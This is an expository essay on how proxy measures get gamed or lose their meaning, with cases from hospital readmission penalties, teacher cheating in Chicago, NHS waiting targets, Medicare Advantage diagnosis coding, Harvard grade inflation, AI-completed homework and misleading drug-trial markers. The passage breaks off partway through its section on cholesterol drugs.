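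The dispute is about whether the penalties caused deaths. Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2018) studied 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals. After adjustment for patients' risk, the 30-day readmission rate fell from 20.0% before the penalties to 18.4% once they were in force, while the 30-day death rate rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. If the penalties caused both changes, there was almost one extra death for every readmission avoided. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the penalties from the effects of everything else that changed over those years.

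Wadhera and colleagues (2018) accounted for earlier trends in a study of about 8 million hospital stays. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of discharge was already rising before the law, by 0.27 percentage points between the two 30-month periods that preceded it. The next two increases were 0.49 and 0.52 points. The death rate after pneumonia also rose faster than before, but the rate after heart attacks did not. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, as would be expected if hospitals had turned away people who needed a bed.

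However, the same study found no significant increase in deaths within 45 days of admission, which include deaths in hospital. If hospitals send dying patients home or to a hospice sooner, more deaths occur after discharge even though nobody dies earlier. Khera and colleagues (2018) found evidence for this explanation. From 2006 to 2014, deaths in hospital fell while deaths after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia, and neither trend changed when Congress approved the penalties or when Medicare introduced them. Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017) found that hospitals with larger falls in readmissions tended to have slightly better trends in mortality after discharge.

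In *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021), the economist Atul Gupta used a stronger design, comparing hospitals that could expect much larger penalties with others under the same national policy. He attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties. About half of the fall in readmissions came from better care, and the rest came from hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. He also found that the penalties reduced deaths from heart attacks. This makes a general rise in deaths unlikely, but it doesn't rule out harm to patients with heart failure, for whom the earlier findings were most worrying.

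## Manipulating the measure

Gaming means raising the proxy M in ways that do nothing for the goal V. A teacher can correct pupils' answer sheets after the exam, and an ambulance service can rewrite the time at which a crew arrived. These actions change only the number, whereas a hospital that becomes more selective about readmissions changes the care its patients get, and a teacher who neglects essays to drill arithmetic still teaches arithmetic.

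### When everyone knows the rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe gaming as a game with two moves. A decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their recorded features. Each person then decides whether to alter those features. Someone with features x chooses the new features y that maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so people alter their features only if the rule would otherwise reject them and they can get accepted for a cost below 2. The decision-maker wants to classify as many people as possible correctly, judged by the features they started with.

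Hardt and colleagues give the example of the number of books in a child's home, which is highly correlated with success at school. If a school selected pupils by this number, parents could fill an attic with unread books. Suppose that families' book collections are spread evenly between 0 and 200, and that the children who would do well are exactly those from homes with at least 100 books. If admission is worth 2 to a family and each extra book costs 0.04, the family will buy up to 50 books to get its child in.

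| Published cut-off | Homes whose children get in | Children classified wrongly | Average number of books bought by qualified families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, if nobody reacts | 100 books or more | 0% | 0 |
| 100, if families react | More than 50 | 25% | 0 |
| 150, if families react | More than 100 | 0% | 12.5 |

Hardt and colleagues propose raising the cut-off by as much as people are willing to fake, as the last row shows. They prove that a program can find a nearly optimal cut-off from examples when the cost function has a simple form, as it does here. For cost functions in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard.

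The higher cut-off restores accuracy, but half of the qualified families now have to buy books they don't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the "social burden" of a rule as the average cost to people who truly qualify. In this example it rises from 0 to 0.5. The remedy also depends on everyone facing the same costs. If books are twice as hard for poor families to afford, those families will buy at most 25, and the school will reject qualified children from poor homes with fewer than 125 books.

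The school could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because information leaks, and outsiders can often infer a rule from the decisions made with it.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian recommendation site, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer can easily make a message longer but loses money by removing the web address it advertises. Their method beat a standard one even when spammers gamed only a little and these assumptions were partly wrong. The reviews were real, but the researchers simulated the spammers' reactions, so the test can't show how real spammers would respond.

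### When a rule rewards real work

Under this model, every change counts as manipulation. Parents who bought books and read them to their children would be treated the same as parents who left the books in the attic. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a rule can lead people to improve rather than game it.

In their example, a teacher gives a grade based on a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework. The teacher sees only the marks. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Studying is then the slowest way to raise either mark. But if the test counts for a share w of the grade, an hour of each activity adds:

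- Studying: 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2
- Cheating: 3w
- Copying: 3(1 − w)

Studying is the best way to raise the grade if the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, and a student who cares only about the grade will cheat.

Sometimes no weights work. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, the student could replace three hours of study with one hour of cheating and one of copying. The marks would stay the same and the student would have an hour left over. In general, the teacher can get the student to spend all their time studying if and only if

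a/c + b/k ≥ 1

where a and b are the points that an hour of study adds to the test and the homework, c is what an hour of cheating adds to the test, and k is what an hour of copying adds to the homework. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second. Software that writes homework makes k larger. If k rose from 3 to 10 in the first case, the sum would fall to 0.87 and no weights would work.

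Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the condition still holds when extra hours bring diminishing gains. They also show that if any grading scheme that never penalises better marks, however complicated, can get the student to study, a weighted sum of the marks can too. Real work has an advantage because it often raises several measures at once, while each kind of gaming may raise only one.

The model leaves out conscience and the risk of punishment, which both make cheating less attractive. It also covers only one round. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes later work by Harris and colleagues in which real improvements carry over to future rounds but gaming doesn't. A decision-maker who judges people repeatedly can then encourage more kinds of good behaviour.

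In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people just short of a cut-off choose manipulation, which is easier but might fail, over improvement, which is harder but reliable.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Chicago used cut-offs of this kind on the Iowa test to decide which pupils to hold back and which schools to put on probation. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) used test records from third to seventh grade to look for teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' answers.

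They combined two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, since real learning tends to last. The other was an unlikely pattern of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Either sign can appear in an honest class, but if each appeared in 5% of honest classes and the two were unrelated, only 0.25% would show both. In Chicago, classes with the most suspicious answers were also much more likely to have scores that jumped and then fell. From the excess of classes with both signs, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. The true share could be higher, because some kinds of cheating, such as giving pupils extra time, leave no odd pattern of answers.

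This is compatible with Jacob's finding that cheating explained very little of the city's overall gains, because a few per cent of classes can't move a city's average far. But fairly small changes in incentives increased cheating strongly, and Jacob and Levitt warn particularly about rules with sharp cut-offs. Some American teachers had much larger incentives. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions merit payments of up to $25,000 in California schools whose scores rose sharply.

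*Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports that the city followed up this indirect statistical evidence with a direct test, retesting more than 100 classes in spring 2002. Scores dropped sharply in the classes that Jacob and Levitt had identified as likely cheaters, while classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept their gains. Regression to the mean alone would not explain this difference, because it would have lowered the scores of both groups.

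### Waiting times in England

From 2001 to 2005, the English government gave every NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals or an ambulance service) a yearly rating of zero to three stars. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this "naming and shaming". The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, many of them for waiting times, and chief executives of trusts with no stars could lose their jobs.

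One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004, although more people were using the departments. It also reports that in 2004–05, hospitals said 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of the patients surveyed said they had.

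Two years earlier, the survey figure had been 69%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but unless they had become worse at it, the eight-point rise suggests that emergency care did get faster. The official figures still made care look much better than patients reported. Some hospitals also met the target in ways that didn't help patients. They left people in ambulances outside until staff could see them within four hours of arrival, or brought in extra staff only while the government was measuring.

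Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Reported performance improved sharply once this target counted towards their star ratings. Inspectors then examined the recorded times of individual calls and saw that, in some services, many were just under eight minutes and very few just over. Traffic and distance would produce a much smoother pattern. They found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their response times.

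The services also decided which calls counted as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls they put in this category ranged from less than 10% in some places to more than half in others. Differences in local health are unlikely to explain such a wide range. A service could improve its record by changing the category of a call, without any ambulance arriving sooner.

Outright falsification may have been less common in hospitals. Auditors who spot-checked waiting-list records at 41 trusts found deliberate misreporting at three and errors at many more. Bevan and Hood accept that there were real improvements but argue that nobody could tell how much gaming had offset them, because the government had no systematic way of checking the data.

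*Gaming in Targetworld* (Hood, 2006) compares the use of targets in British public services to Soviet central planning. Hood used documents and interviews with senior officials to look for three kinds of gaming familiar from Soviet factories, and found all three. Managers held back good results so that the next year's target would not rise, stopped improving once they had met the target, and met it by distorting or misreporting what they did.

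### Diagnoses in private Medicare plans

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare's private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, now belong to one. The government pays each plan a fixed yearly amount per member, whatever care that person goes on to use:

payment = base rate × risk score

The risk score is higher for people with higher expected costs. It depends on characteristics such as age and sex, and on the diagnoses the plan reported for the previous year. The score is meant to prevent insurers from making money by designing plans that attract only healthy people, which they could do with a flat payment.

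But it also gives plans a reason to report more diagnoses. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments, gives an example in its yearly report, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). For an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes, a plan would have received $8,010 in 2022, with $6,726 for his demographic characteristics and $1,284 for the diabetes. If the plan had also reported vascular disease, the payment would have risen by $3,620 to $11,630.

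Medicare uses data from its traditional programme to estimate the value of each diagnosis. That programme mostly pays doctors for each procedure, so they gain little by recording every illness. Private plans work harder to find diagnoses. They send staff to members' homes to assess their health, and pay nurses to search old medical charts for conditions that doctors didn't report. Some also pay doctors for each diagnosis.

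Many of the extra diagnoses may be correct. They still raise payments above what Medicare would have spent on the same people in the traditional programme, because the formula's values reflect that programme's less complete records.

A high average risk score doesn't prove that a plan reports extra diagnoses, since its members might be sicker. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) addressed this problem by studying whole counties. If sick people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average score across both groups stays the same. If private plans report more diagnoses for the same people, the county's average rises as more people join them. For example, if private plans raise scores by 10%, and another 10% of a county's members join one, the county's average should rise by about 1%.

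Geruso and Layton found that people's risk scores were 6 to 16% higher in private plans than they would have been in traditional Medicare. According to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), the highest scores came from the plans most closely integrated with doctors, such as doctor-owned plans. Insurers need doctors to record the diagnoses, which is easier to arrange within one company.

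### Checking the diagnoses

Government auditors checked diagnoses with a high risk of error against medical records and found that the records didn't support 70% of them. That rate doesn't apply to diagnoses in general, because the auditors chose the ones they most suspected. Among diagnoses of acute stroke that appeared on a single doctor's claim but on no hospital claim, 96% were wrong. The auditors concluded that these patients had generally had a stroke in the past.

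MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, who used test results and medical records to compare people of similar age and sex in private plans and traditional Medicare. Diabetes was more common in private plans, but obesity and chronic kidney disease were not. However, another study found that in the data that determine payment, private plans reported obesity 96% more often than traditional Medicare, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease 56% more often.

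Meyers and colleagues, cited by MedPAC, followed patients whose doctors joined practices owned by large companies. Two years later, the risk scores of those in private plans had risen by 25%. But these patients weren't using more care, and risk scores based on their prescriptions hadn't risen. If the patients had become that much sicker, at least one of those two measures would probably have increased.

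### The size of the overpayment

MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion (14%) more on private plans in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in the traditional programme. Most of this, about $57 billion, comes from favourable selection, meaning that the people who join private plans tend to cost less than their risk scores predict, even before the plans do anything. Extra coding accounts for $22 billion, and other differences reduce the total by about $3 billion.

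The coding estimate starts from a projection that people in private plans will have risk scores about 10% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare. To compensate, Medicare cuts every private plan's scores by 5.9%, which leaves them about 4% too high (1.10 × 0.941 = 1.035).

The cut works like the higher cut-off in the books example and has the same drawback. In 2024, plans with a combined 16% of all private members had so little extra coding that they lost more from the cut than they had gained from the coding. Plans that coded aggressively kept much of their advantage.

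MedPAC shows how reporting more diagnoses can distort competition, using three imaginary plans that cover the same people at a cost of $900 a month each. A plan of ordinary quality with a risk score of 0.97 receives $15 a month per member to spend on extra benefits. A plan with the same risk score and the top quality rating receives $49. A plan of ordinary quality that raises its risk score to 1.03 by reporting more diagnoses receives $52. An insurer could therefore offer members more extra benefits by searching their charts for diagnoses than by earning the top quality rating.

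Insurers dispute the estimates. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of the agency that runs Medicare put the extra coding at 1.5 to 2%, compared with MedPAC's 10%. Buck also cites a report that a change in MedPAC's methods nearly quadrupled its estimate of overpayments for 2024, although the programme hadn't changed. Better Medicare Alliance (2026) had earlier objected that MedPAC compares two very different models of care and ignores the benefits that private plans provide.

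MedPAC's estimates are uncertain. Within a single year, it lowered its figure for extra coding in 2025 from 16% to 12%, mainly because of new data. Buck's comparison may also overstate the disagreement over payments, because the 10% is MedPAC's figure before the cut that Medicare applies to every plan. But MedPAC lists three recent studies that used different methods, and all of them found slightly more extra coding than MedPAC did. The benefits of private plans are relevant to how much the government should spend on them, but they aren't evidence that the reported diagnoses are accurate.

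Between 2024 and 2026, Medicare phased in a new version of the formula that removes or limits the payments for diagnoses that private plans had reported unusually often. MedPAC calculated the 2024 scores under both versions and found that members of private plans scored about 18% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare under the old version and about 9% higher under the new one. The members and their health were the same in both calculations, so about half of the gap depended on which diagnoses the formula paid for.

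## Grade inflation and homework done by AI

Grades can stop being informative about learning even if no one falsifies a record. Teachers may give higher marks for the same work, or AI may do the work for the student. Either can raise a grade while the student learns no more than before, or even less.

### How A's became the usual grade

A's made up 24% of grades at Harvard College in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. The figures come from *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the college's dean of undergraduate education. In philosophy courses the share rose from 30% to 66% in ten years, according to *I Voted for the Cap on A's* (Rinard, 2026).

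Higher grades might reflect better work, since Harvard students reported spending 6.3 hours a week on each course outside class in 2025, up from 5.55 in 2015. But the student handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction", which can't describe most of the work in a college. Nearly all the faculty Claybaugh's office surveyed were seriously concerned about grading, and about half said they couldn't give the grades students had earned.

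Part of the reason is that instructors compete for students. High enrolment guarantees teaching work for graduate students and can help a department get new posts. Instructors also worry about the scores students give them in course evaluations, which became compulsory after a faculty vote in 2008. Many believe these scores affect their careers. At Harvard, grades predict the scores only slightly and workload doesn't predict them at all, but instructors act on the belief that both matter.

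This is a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint, but each person gains by abandoning it. Suppose two similar courses share 100 students. If the instructors grade alike, each gets 50 students, but if only one is lenient, that instructor gets 70. Each instructor also values trustworthy grades as much as 10 extra students, and each lenient instructor destroys half of that value. The table shows one instructor's payoff, measured in students.

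| | The other grades strictly | The other grades leniently |
|---|---|---|
| Grade strictly | 60 | 35 |
| Grade leniently | 75 | 50 |

Each instructor gets 15 more by grading leniently, whatever the other does, so both grade leniently and end up with 50. They would each get 60 if both graded strictly, but an instructor who returns to strict grading alone drops to 35.

When most grades are A's, a single A-minus stands out, and students told Claybaugh's office that they were "terrified" of getting one. They therefore choose courses that seem to guarantee an A over courses they would find more valuable.

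### What a ceiling hides

Harvard has no grade above an A, so as grades rise, more students get the top grade. To see how this affects the information in a grade, suppose that the quality of students' work follows a bell curve that hasn't changed since 2005, and that instructors always give A's to the best work. The table shows the average quality of the work that receives each grade, in standard deviations from the mean.

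| | Share of A's | Work that gets an A | Work that gets a lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 24% | +1.30 | −0.41 |
| 2015 | 40.3% | +0.96 | −0.65 |
| 2025 | 60.2% | +0.64 | −0.97 |

An A now gives about half as much information about a student as it did in 2005, but a lower grade gives more than twice as much. An employer who only wants to avoid the weakest students might hardly notice a problem. Prize committees and graduate schools, which choose among the strongest, have lost most of the information they used from grades.

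Grade inflation left little room to distinguish among Harvard's top students. In 2025, the university's highest degree honour, summa cum laude, required a grade point average of 3.989 out of 4. If a student takes 32 courses and an A-minus counts as 3.67, one A-minus gives an average of 3.990 and two give 3.979. One unlucky exam or strict marker in four years could therefore decide whether a student received the honour.

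When grades stop separating the best students, the people choosing among them use other measures. Claybaugh reports that some prize committees rely on confidential letters, and others on their own sense of which courses are demanding. These are proxies too, and students can't see how the committees weigh them. Students also try to stand out through extra qualifications and pre-professional clubs. Because no grade is higher than an A, students who are sure of one seldom do more for the course, so the grade becomes a weaker incentive as well as a weaker measure.

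### The cap and its critics

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences voted 458 to 201 to limit A's. From autumn 2027, an instructor with n students may give at most 0.2n + 4 A's, with no limit on A-minuses. This allows up to six A's in a seminar of 10 and up to 34 in a lecture course of 150 (Harvard FAS, *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*). Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of letter grades. Under the assumptions behind the table above, an A would then indicate work 1.09 standard deviations above the mean.

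A common limit on A's prevents both instructors from attracting students with extra A's and means that neither has to be the only strict grader. The faculty also voted to award honours by students' average percentile rank within their courses, which captures differences that letter grades hide. Instructors can opt out of both measures by grading a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

The Subcommittee on Grading's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026) allows the four additional A's because small courses attract advanced and highly motivated students. As a result, up to 60% of a class of ten can receive an A, but only 23% of a class of 150. Someone reading a transcript would need to know the size of each class to interpret the grade.

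A more basic objection is that a cap fixes how many students get A's, not how good their work has to be. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argues that the university has confused a common standard with a common distribution. Only well-prepared students take courses such as Mathematics 55, so work that misses an A there might easily earn one elsewhere. And if every student at Harvard learned more next year, the share of A's would stay the same. This matters less to a prize committee comparing students than to a student who wants to know whether they have mastered the material.

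Critics also expect students to stop helping one another. Richard Thomas, a classicist who opposed the cap, said it would probably breed "cut-throat competition" in classes of 20 or fewer (*Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades*, Harvard Magazine). Yu (2026), in *Fewer A’s Shouldn’t Mean Fewer Friends*, replies that many problem sets are too hard to do alone, so students will still have to work together. In a lecture course of 150, helping a friend can lower a student's rank by at most one place, which is little reason to refuse. Thomas's worry is more plausible for a seminar, where each classmate has more effect on a student's chance of an A.

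The record elsewhere isn't encouraging. Claybaugh notes that Princeton and Wellesley capped A's and that their faculties voted to lift the caps within ten years. Yale circulated data on grades instead, and grades stayed high. At Harvard, publicity seems to have had some effect. Fox News, citing the student newspaper, reported that the share of A's fell to 53.4% in autumn 2025, after Claybaugh's report and well before the faculty had voted on any cap. But that is only one semester, and instructors knew the college was watching.

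Claybaugh has urged faculty to follow the cap a year early. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) describes arts courses that are replacing "vibes-based" grading with more concrete measures of performance, or considering dropping letter grades. These measures make it easier to justify refusing a student an A, but they could also lead students to concentrate on whatever the instructor counts, as in the multitask model.

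### Lenient teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland

Grade inflation can mislead employers, and if grades are more than labels, it may also harm students. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lenient grading affects what students learn and earn. The study used records of high school students in Los Angeles from 2004 to 2013 and in Maryland from 2013 to 2023. The Maryland records also covered the students' time in college and at work.

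Their method splits each student's grade into parts:

grade = what the student's record predicts + the teacher's leniency + chance

A teacher is lenient if students get higher grades than their records predict. Each record includes the student's score on that year's standardised test in the subject, earlier scores and grades, absences and suspensions. Denning and colleagues estimated each teacher's leniency from other years' classes, so that an unusually good class couldn't make its teacher look lenient. They compared the later results of students who had more and less lenient maths and English teachers, adjusting for how much those teachers tended to raise test scores and improve behaviour.

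In Los Angeles, students whose teachers were one standard deviation more lenient scored 0.024 standard deviations lower in maths the next year and 0.021 lower in English. These effects are small. Having teachers who are one standard deviation better than average at raising test scores has about five times as large an effect in maths and three times as large an effect in English. In Maryland, the effect of leniency on test scores was even smaller, but students of lenient teachers were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be in college a year after high school, and they earned $56 to $145 a year less over the first six years.

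Denning and colleagues estimate that for each year of teaching, one such teacher reduces the lifetime earnings of about 92 students by a total of $213,872, or roughly $2,300 each. The estimate assumes that the percentage loss in the first six years of work continues for a whole career.

Leniency about failing, measured by how readily each teacher gave a D or better to students who might otherwise have failed, had different effects. Teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient in this way had no effect on later test scores, but their students were less likely to repeat a year (by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland) and slightly more likely to graduate from high school. In Maryland, their students were also more likely to enrol in two-year college programmes but less likely to enrol in or complete four-year degrees.

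The difference makes sense because an F not only describes a student's work but also makes the student retake the course, and may lead them to drop out. Raising an F to a passing grade prevents this, while raising a B to an A has no such benefit and removes a reason to study.

The students weren't assigned to teachers at random, so lenient teachers might differ in ways the records don't show. If their students had earned the higher grades by learning useful things the tests miss, such as how to work in groups, they should have done better later on, but they did worse. Denning and colleagues also checked whether information they had left out, such as test scores from two years earlier, could explain their estimates of leniency, and it made almost no difference.

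The results apply less directly to Harvard. They come from comparing lenient teachers with stricter ones in the same period, so they don't measure what happens when every teacher becomes more lenient. College students may also respond differently from 15-year-olds.

### Grades in courses that AI can do

Students' marks can also rise when software improves the work they hand in, even if teachers grade exactly as before. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, looked for this effect in 507,076 grades from 319 courses at a large public university in Texas, covering every autumn from 2018 to 2025.

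Texas law requires public universities to post their syllabuses online. Chirikov used those for autumn 2022, published three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to calculate what share of each course's tasks consisted of writing or coding. He then compared how grades changed in courses with more and fewer of these tasks. Grades had followed similar trends in these courses before ChatGPT. Afterwards, the share of A's rose 13 percentage points more in courses with only writing and coding tasks than in courses with none.

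Few courses are at either extreme. On average, writing and coding made up 24% of the tasks, so the estimate implies a rise of about 3 points in a typical course (0.24 × 13). The actual share of A's, the top grade, rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. Most of the new A's seem to have replaced A-minuses and B-pluses.

Chirikov divided the courses by how much homework and other take-home work counted towards the grade. Where it counted for less than the median of 30%, writing and coding tasks had almost no effect on the share of A's (1.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance). The effect was 16 points larger in courses where take-home work counted for more. If students had used AI to learn more, or if better students had moved into courses with such tasks, grades should also have risen in the courses that rely on supervised exams.

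This is good evidence that AI was doing some of the homework, but the 16-point effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 29 points. Chirikov saw only final grades, not marks for each piece of work, and had no data on who used AI. If instructors in courses with a lot of written homework also became more lenient after 2022, perhaps because they couldn't tell which essays were genuine, the grades would look much the same.

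### Better homework and worse exams

To find out whether students learn less, researchers need homework marks and exam marks for the same students. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) uses both for 26,811 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. The records cover 30 months and include how long each homework assignment took. In a June 2025 survey, about 80% of the pupils said they used generative AI and gave the month they started.

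Strömberg and colleagues compared each pupil's marks before and after the month they started using AI with the marks of pupils who never used it. The two groups had almost identical results beforehand. Within about six months of starting, the users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

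The losses were concentrated among pupils who seemed to be letting AI do their homework. Of the pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any pupil without AI. These fast finishers got high homework marks but very low exam marks. Users who spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took the same time. Pupils who used AI for less than an hour a week lost about 5% in exams, compared with 30% for those who used it for five hours or more.

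The damage took longer to appear in the entrance exams for high school and college, which cover several years of work. Pupils who had used AI for at least two years scored 24% lower in the high school exam and 18% lower in the college exam. These figures are less certain than those for the monthly exams because few pupils had started that early. Each pupil also sat the entrance exams only once or twice, so Strömberg and colleagues couldn't check for earlier trends.

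The main weakness of the design is that pupils chose when to start using AI. Someone who loses interest in school might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five pupils who weren't using AI had such a large fall in their exam scores within six months. Their reply is most convincing for 2022 and 2023, when most pupils who gave up on school would not have had AI. Pupils also reported their starting dates from memory, although teachers told them to look up when they had registered.

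The effect is still surprisingly large. A fall of 20% is 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average scores, while the time saved on homework was only 5 to 6% of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework teaches more per hour than most other study, and that pupils who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study measured neither.

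A randomised trial they cite, by Bastani and colleagues (2025), gives some support. It involved about a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom got an AI tutor that would answer their maths questions directly. Those students did better on practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a closed-book exam. By contrast, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor designed for teaching than from an active-learning class. So the harm seems to depend on whether students use AI to avoid the work.

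### Why homework is a special proxy

Most of the gaming in the last section had little effect on the goal itself. When a Chicago teacher altered an answer sheet, the pupil knew as much as before. Homework is different because students learn partly by doing it.

Let e be the work a student does and a the work AI does, both in marks. In the simplest case,

homework mark M = e + a

learning V = e

Suppose that without AI, a student's homework mark equals how much they learn. A student who used to earn 70 marks now lets AI contribute 60 and does only 25 marks' worth of work. The mark, which is the proxy, rises to 85, but learning, which is the goal, falls from 70 to 25 because the student does less of the work that produces it.

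If students differ in how much they rely on AI, higher homework marks can even go with less learning. Among the Chinese pupils who used AI and had above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores did worse in exams. A teacher who used homework to identify struggling pupils would have missed those who were learning least.

Exam results should have revealed the problem, but each teacher usually sees only one subject. A fall this large in a single subject happens in about 4% of cases even among pupils who don't use AI, so it wouldn't look extraordinary. Pupils and parents see all the subjects, but the decline takes months and the homework marks reassure them.

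### Moving the test into an exam hall

Students in a compulsory course in organisation and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway took the exam at home from 2021 to 2024 and could use any source. In 2025 they took it under supervision, without books or the internet. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) compares the results of 1,066 students over the five years. Between 3% and 6% failed each year until 2024, and 18.4% failed in 2025. The share of A's hardly changed.

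The weakest students may not have needed AI to pass. Few students failed in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have helped them. If AI had been hiding failures, the failure rate should have dropped once students began to use it, but it rose slightly up to 2023 and fell only in 2024. The new exam also took away students' notes and added time pressure and nerves, which could account for much of the change. Results from a supervised exam given in the same course before ChatGPT would help to separate these causes, but the study includes none.

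Exams are proxies too. A closed-book exam measures what someone can remember and write alone in a few hours, which leaves out planning a long essay or revising a weak argument. Claybaugh recommends seated exams partly because they tend to spread grades out more. But a wider spread doesn't show that an exam measures learning better, since random marks would also be spread out.

The Chinese results are more convincing because they don't depend on one kind of exam. Scores fell in monthly exams written by the pupils' own teachers, in county-wide exams, and in entrance exams set and marked by outside experts. Worse exam technique alone would be less likely to lower scores in all three, so the pupils probably did know less.

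Even so, all of these exams test what pupils can do without AI, and many pupils will use it at work. A closed-book exam is a poor measure of whether students can write reports with the tools they will have in a job, while an unsupervised essay has become a worse measure of whether they understand the subject themselves. The Norwegian course didn't define which of these abilities its grades certified, and one exam may not measure both.

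## Medical markers that stand in for health

In drug trials, a surrogate endpoint is a marker that researchers use in place of how patients feel, function or survive. A laboratory value may predict very well who will die, but a drug that improves it may still save no one, or even kill people. This is the causal kind of Goodhart effect, in which acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

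A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, and many survivors have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with these beats were more likely to die suddenly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* describes the plausible mechanism they had in mind. An extra beat comes before the ventricle has filled, and it can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to save lives, but nobody knew whether it did.

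The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this on people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave patients one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and recorded their heartbeats to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people for this phase, and the drugs had worked in 1,727. Only these patients, whose marker had already improved on a drug, entered the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

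After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In the final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported, the deaths came to 63 of 755 on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo. The abstract of the final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), divides them by cause:

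| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Drugs that suppressed irregular beats had greatly increased deaths from irregular rhythms, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and new heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so a trial that measured only those would not have revealed the harm. Doctors would probably not have noticed it in ordinary practice either, because each would see too small a difference. A doctor with 30 such patients would expect about one death in ten months without the drugs and two or three with them.

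The researchers kept testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II. They also stopped this trial early, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* accepts the warning against using flecainide after a heart attack, but argues that doctors extended it to other heart diseases without direct evidence.

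### Cholesterol and HIV

People with more HDL cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks, so drug companies looked for ways to raise it. Pfizer's torcetrapib did so by blocking a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. The company tested it on 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72%, and LDL, the harmful kind of cholesterol, had fallen by 25%.

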